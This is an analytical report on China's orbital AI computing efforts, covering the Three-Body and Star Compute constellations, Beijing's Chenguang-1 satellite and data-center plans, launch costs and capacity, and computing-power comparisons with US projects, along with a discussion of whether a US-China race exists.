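On May 14, 2025, a Long March 2D rocket launched the first 12 satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation from Jiuquan in northwestern China. Zhejiang Lab, a nonprofit research institute in Hangzhou, leads the project, while its partners build and own the satellites. ADA Space, a private company in Chengdu, built the first 12. They carry 30 terabytes of storage in total and can exchange data by laser at up to 100 gigabits per second, according to a launch report on Electrical e-Library. Starlink's lasers are equally fast, but Google wants 100 times that rate between its satellites.

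News reports disagree about the satellites' computing power. Yicai's *China Launches Satellite Group to Boost Space Computing Power, Xinhua Reports* gives 744 trillion operations per second (TOPS) for each satellite and 5,000 TOPS for all 12, but 12 times 744 is almost 9,000. According to *活力中国调研行｜把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转* (戴, 2026), a report from a visit to the lab, 744 TOPS is the figure for the most powerful satellite, which explains the discrepancy. The average would then be a little over 400 TOPS.

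Zhejiang Lab wants 1,000 satellites with a total computing power of 1 million TOPS by about 2032. A satellite would then pass over any place on Earth every three minutes. When the first 12 were launched, the lab's director, Wang Jian, spoke of "thousands of satellites" with the same total computing power, according to China Daily's *China launches space computing satellite constellation* (2025).

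ADA Space has a separate plan, called Star Compute, for 2,800 satellites. Live Science's *China is building a constellation of AI supercomputers in space* mistakenly treats the two plans as one. They are easy to confuse because ADA Space counts the same 12 satellites as the first group of its own constellation, so adding the two constellations together would count those satellites twice.

By July 2026, Zhejiang Lab and its partners had installed 20 AI models on the satellites. *三体计算星座* (蒋, 宁 and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the results. On November 12, 2025, a satellite taking routine pictures detected a fire in northwestern China and marked the extent of the flames and smoke. On February 6, 2026, three satellites identified frozen bodies of water by taking images, sharing them by laser, running the model in orbit and sending down the result.

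Two of the satellites also carry X-ray detectors for astronomy. Dai reports that an onboard model checks whether a signal is a gamma-ray burst, which cuts daily transmissions to Earth from hundreds of megabytes to tens of kilobytes. It also shortens processing from hours to seconds, so other telescopes could turn toward a burst before it fades.

The constellation gained two more satellites on July 24, 2026. One carries a GPU from the Chinese company MetaX, and its makers want to show that a domestic chip can work reliably in orbit. The other is a weather satellite that runs forecasting models on board. 汪 and 盛 (2026), in *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网*, quote a project engineer who says that a conventional forecast takes hours and comes out four times a day, while one of the onboard models needs only minutes. This comparison overstates the satellite's advantage, because a forecast for tomorrow depends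 on the state of the atmosphere over a very large area, and a single satellite observes only the strip below it. The onboard model may be useful for warning of a storm already in the satellite's view.

Wang says there is no hurry to decide what the constellation is for, because nobody foresaw washing machines and refrigerators when electricity was new. A research institute can reasonably take that view, but it would be a poor basis for borrowing money to build 1,000 satellites.

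### ADA Space's second group

ADA Space launched eight more satellites on October 14, 2026, two weeks after Google's prototype reached orbit. According to *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network* (Deng, 2026), the company will use them to try to train a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, in orbit. It will also test large fold-out radiators and a 10-kilowatt-class liquid cooling system, which could handle ten times the power of Google's prototype but only about a twelfth of the power of a modern rack. ADA Space has announced the experiments but does not appear to have published results.

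ADA Space has also done more than any other Chinese constellation builder to offer computing to people on the ground. In November 2025 it ran Alibaba's general-purpose language model Qwen3 on its satellites. In April 2026 it announced that models in orbit had controlled AI agents on Earth and passed 19 tests by a state telecommunications institute. It plans 2,800 satellites, 2,400 for inference and 400 for training.

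ADA Space's schedule is ambitious. The company wants about 1,000 satellites in service before 2030 and has launched 20. To meet that goal, it would have to launch about 26 a month for the next three years.

### Beijing's gigawatt plan

On November 27, 2025, a few weeks after Google announced Suncatcher, Beijing's science commission and the Astro-future Institute of Space Technology presented a plan for data centers in a dawn-dusk orbit at 700 to 800 kilometers. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Beijing institute plans to build space data centers*, give the eventual size as 16 data centers with about 16 gigawatts in total. The institute's president, Zhang Shancong, described three phases, according to 上海证券报's *太空算力真火，创企3个月融资已3轮*:

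- By 2027, satellites with a total of 200 kilowatts and 1 million TOPS would process data collected in space.
- From 2028 to 2030, a second group would process data sent up from the ground, and engineers would learn to assemble large structures in orbit.
- From 2031 to 2035, factories would mass-produce satellites that dock with one another to form large data centers.

It isn't clear how much of the 16 gigawatts Beijing expects to have by 2035. EHangzhou's *Chinese tech firms race to build AI computing capabilities in space* (2025) mentions a system of more than one gigawatt but calls the 2035 data center "megawatt-scale", a thousand times smaller. That may be a mistake, though a few megawatts would be a much more believable target.

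The institute controls Orbital Chenguang, a company founded in late 2024 to build the satellites. In April 2026 the company announced 57.7 billion yuan ($8.4 billion) of bank financing. 上海证券报 reports that the total mixes credit agreements with letters of intent, so it is an upper limit on what the company might borrow rather than money it has received. Semafor's *China bets on data centers in space* (2026) instead describes the total as commitments from state-owned or state-linked banks. Orbital Chenguang has also sold shares in three rounds, to investors that include Beijing city funds and Baidu's venture arm.

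Its first satellite, Chenguang-1, was due around the end of 2025 and reached orbit on July 24, 2026, on the same rocket as the two Three-Body satellites. It weighs about 400 kilograms, generates up to 6 kilowatts and carries a server with eight AI chips. It operates at 270 volts, more than any other spacecraft in orbit, according to *北京太空数据中心建设取得重大阶段性进展，稳步推进“算力上天* (张, 2026). A higher voltage needs less current for the same power, so the wires can be thinner. This saves little copper in a small satellite but would save a great deal in a large one.

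Zhang also says that the satellite's flexible graphene radiator can shed 500 watts per square meter. This is ordinary, since any good radiator can shed that much from one side at a little over 40°C. Graphene's advantage, if it has one, is that a thin sheet weighs less and folds up for launch. But the satellite as a whole weighs 67 kilograms per kilowatt, more than three times as much as a Starlink v2 mini.

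The Astro-future Institute finished its tests by November 27, 2026, and opened the satellite to outside users. Zhang expects to work on a second-generation test satellite in 2027. Beijing's first target is 200 kilowatts by the end of that year, which would take 33 satellites like the first, so it will almost certainly miss the target unless the next satellites are much bigger.

### The state contractor and other announcements

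In January 2026, China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), the state company that builds the Long March rockets, also promised to build "gigawatt-class space digital-intelligence infrastructure" as part of its five-year plan, Chen reported for Reuters. CASC listed the project alongside space tourism and resource development, and ISS Tracker's *China eyes space resources, space tourism and on-orbit digital infrastructure* interprets the promise as a statement of intent without confirmed funding or a schedule. At the Starlink v2 mini's ratio of power to mass, one gigawatt of capacity would weigh more than six times everything the world launched in 2025.

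The startup Zhongke Tiansuan wants to have 10,000 GPUs and a one-square-kilometer solar array in space by 2030, according to Caixin Global (2026). On Google's assumptions about solar panels, an array that size would produce about 270 megawatts, enough for almost 200,000 GPUs, or nearly 20 times as many as the startup wants.

| Program | In orbit by early December 2026 | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Three-Body (Zhejiang Lab) | 14 satellites, including 12 built by ADA Space | 1,000 satellites by about 2032 |
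| Star Compute (ADA Space) | 20 satellites, including the same 12 | About 1,000 before 2030 and 2,800 before 2035 |
| Beijing's data centers | Chenguang-1 | 200 kilowatts by 2027 and eventually 16 gigawatts |
| CASC | No satellite identified | Gigawatt-class infrastructure |
| Zhongke Tiansuan | No satellite identified | 10,000 GPUs by 2030 |

### How much computing power has flown

北京青年报's *太空数据中心在轨技术试验平台上线运行 北京面向全国开放卫星在轨算力* (2026) puts Chenguang-1's computing power at 25,000 trillion operations per second (TOPS), more than 30 times that of the best Three-Body satellite. Part of that difference may arise because the figure is for operations on 4-bit numbers. Multiplying shorter numbers takes less circuitry, and as a rough rule a chip can do twice as many operations each time their length is halved. By that rule, Chenguang-1 can do about 12,500 TOPS with 8-bit numbers and about 6,250 TOPS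 with 16-bit numbers. Companies often use 4-bit numbers for inference but mostly need 8 or 16 bits for training.

For comparison, Nvidia's B200, a GPU used in many AI data centers, delivers about 4,500 TOPS with 8-bit numbers. The reports on Three-Body don't specify a precision, so the table assumes 8 bits. It also assumes that Google's prototype carries Trillium chips, which Google rates at about 1,800 TOPS each.

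| Satellite or constellation | 8-bit TOPS | Equivalent in B200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Most powerful of the first Three-Body satellites | 744 | One-sixth |
| All 12 of the first Three-Body satellites | 5,000 | 1.1 |
| Chenguang-1 | 12,500 | 2.8 |
| Google's prototype, with one TPU running | 1,800 | 0.4 |
| Three-Body with all 1,000 satellites | 1,000,000 | 220 |

If the Three-Body figures are for 4-bit numbers, their equivalents should be halved. Chenguang-1's should also be halved if its rating assumes that the chips can skip half the numbers because they are zeros, as manufacturers' ratings sometimes do.

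Even with this uncertainty, the constellation's computing power is small. The 12 satellites launched in May 2025 together have about as much as a single B200 chip. The full constellation would match about three racks of 72 B200s each, so a handful of the rack-sized satellites that Google plans for 2029 could outperform it. That is enough for Zhejiang Lab to recognize fires, but not to run a large chatbot service.

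Beijing's computing capacity is growing much faster on the ground than in orbit. 北京日报's *京研“算力上天”技术启动验证* (2026) reports that the city added 22,000 petaflops in the first half of 2026 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If the city counts 16-bit operations, it added capacity equal to Chenguang-1's about every 75 minutes.

### Who can use the satellites

Most of China's computing satellites process data they collect themselves. The North University of China-1, launched on November 7, 2026, is typical. It filters and analyzes its photographs and video before sending anything to Earth, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Advances Orbital Intelligence with Dual Launches of Defense and Edge Computing* (2026). An engineer at Zhejiang Lab says that less than a tenth of the useful data from conventional satellites reaches the ground.

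Chenguang-1 is closer to a general-purpose computer. Its users include China Mobile's research institute, and it has run four specialized models and two general ones. Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, which ran the heat tests on BUPT-1, offers a similar service on its own satellites. Users submit a program, watch it run and receive the results without having to make special arrangements for each experiment. The service had completed hundreds of jobs for more than 100 users by the end of August, according to Global Times' *World’s first space-based computing cloud enters routine on-orbit service* (2026).

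These users are mostly testing whether software works in space, which they can't do on the ground, and are not using orbit to run chatbots more cheaply.

### Rockets

China has made progress toward reusable rockets, but its computing constellations don't yet benefit. Zhuque-3, built by the private company LandSpace, reached orbit on its first flight in December 2025 but lost its booster during the landing attempt. CASC's Long March 12A did the same later that month. By September 2026, Zhuque-3 and another CASC rocket, the Long March 10B, had each recovered a booster, according to *两大银行百亿元“陪跑”，助力企业将超千颗计算卫星送上天* (胡, 2026). A third company first flew its reusable rocket that month and has not yet attempted a recovery.

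胡 mentions no Chinese booster that had flown again. SpaceX needed 15 months to get from its first landing to its first reuse.

For now, the satellites launch on single-use rockets. Xu Guoguang, the chief designer of one of these rockets, puts the cost of reaching a 500-kilometer sun-synchronous orbit at around 40,000 yuan ($5,800) per kilogram. That is less than the $7,000 per kilogram SpaceX charges on a rideshare flight but well above the per-kilogram price of a full Falcon 9. If Orbital Chenguang borrowed all 57.7 billion yuan and spent it on launches at this price, it could lift about 1,440 tonnes but would have no money left to build the satellites. At the Starlink v2 mini's power-to-mass ratio, satellites with that total mass would generate 70 megawatts, 7 percent of the power of one planned data center.

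Launch capacity is just as serious a problem. Lijian-1, the rocket that carried Chenguang-1, has launched 110 satellites since 2022, but their total mass is just over 16 tonnes (付, 2026, *力箭一号“一箭5星”发射成功*). A Falcon 9 can lift that much in one flight. An executive at the rocket company Galactic Energy told 胡 that China has too many satellites for its rockets. The computing constellations also have to compete for launches with two enormous internet constellations.

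### Is there a race?

In the United States, people who want more support for orbital computing often describe it as part of a race with China. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, argues that keeping an edge in AI "will require terawatts of power" and presents orbit as a possible way to get it. A terawatt is about twice the average output of all American power plants. This forecast of AI's electricity demand makes orbit attractive to anyone who accepts it, but it would be just as important if China had no satellites.

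The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warns in *The Final Frontier* (2025) that China's close ties between civilian and military space work make it hard to tell commercial innovation from military capability. This applies to satellites that process their own images, since a model that can find a fire within minutes could be retrained to find ships. The operators describe only civilian uses, though they would have little reason to advertise military ones.

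Some press coverage also frames orbital computing as a competition between SpaceX and China. *Newsweek* mentioned the race with China in its headline about SpaceX's license, and Tom's Hardware presented Beijing's alliance of chip and satellite companies as a challenge to Musk.

Chinese organizations give several reasons for computing in orbit. Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) cites limits on energy and land, as Google does. Zhejiang Lab calls its constellation a global public good and invites foreign scientists to use it. Beijing's officials focus mostly on industry and hope that orbital data centers will create customers for the city's reusable rockets and AI companies. But Beijing, like some Americans, also uses the language of competition and has called orbital computing the next strategic high ground, according to DIGITIMES.

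The dates give no evidence that either country started because of the other. Zhejiang Lab presented Three-Body in November 2024, a year before Google announced Suncatcher. Beijing published its plan soon after Google's announcement, but Orbital Chenguang already existed and expected to launch its first satellite within months. But American plans do influence newer Chinese ones. The companies behind Space String, a constellation of more than 1,000 satellites announced in September 2026, cite SpaceX's project as a reference.

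China leads in the number of computing satellites in orbit and probably in their total computing power. Chenguang-1 and the first 12 Three-Body satellites together have about as much computing power as four B200 chips. Google's four TPUs and the Nvidia chip on Starcloud's satellite together match about two, and Google can use only one of its TPUs at a time. A lead equivalent to two chips is very weak evidence of who could build a gigawatt of computing in orbit. That depends much more on cheap launches, where SpaceX is years ahead.

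China and the United States compete directly for room in orbit. Beijing wants its data centers at 700 to 800 kilometers, and SpaceX's license allows it almost 245,000 satellites in sun-synchronous orbits between 707 and 744 kilometers. The license doesn't bind China, and no international body assigns positions in low orbit. If both plans went ahead, American and Chinese operators would have to share their satellites' positions and agree on which satellite moves when two come too close.
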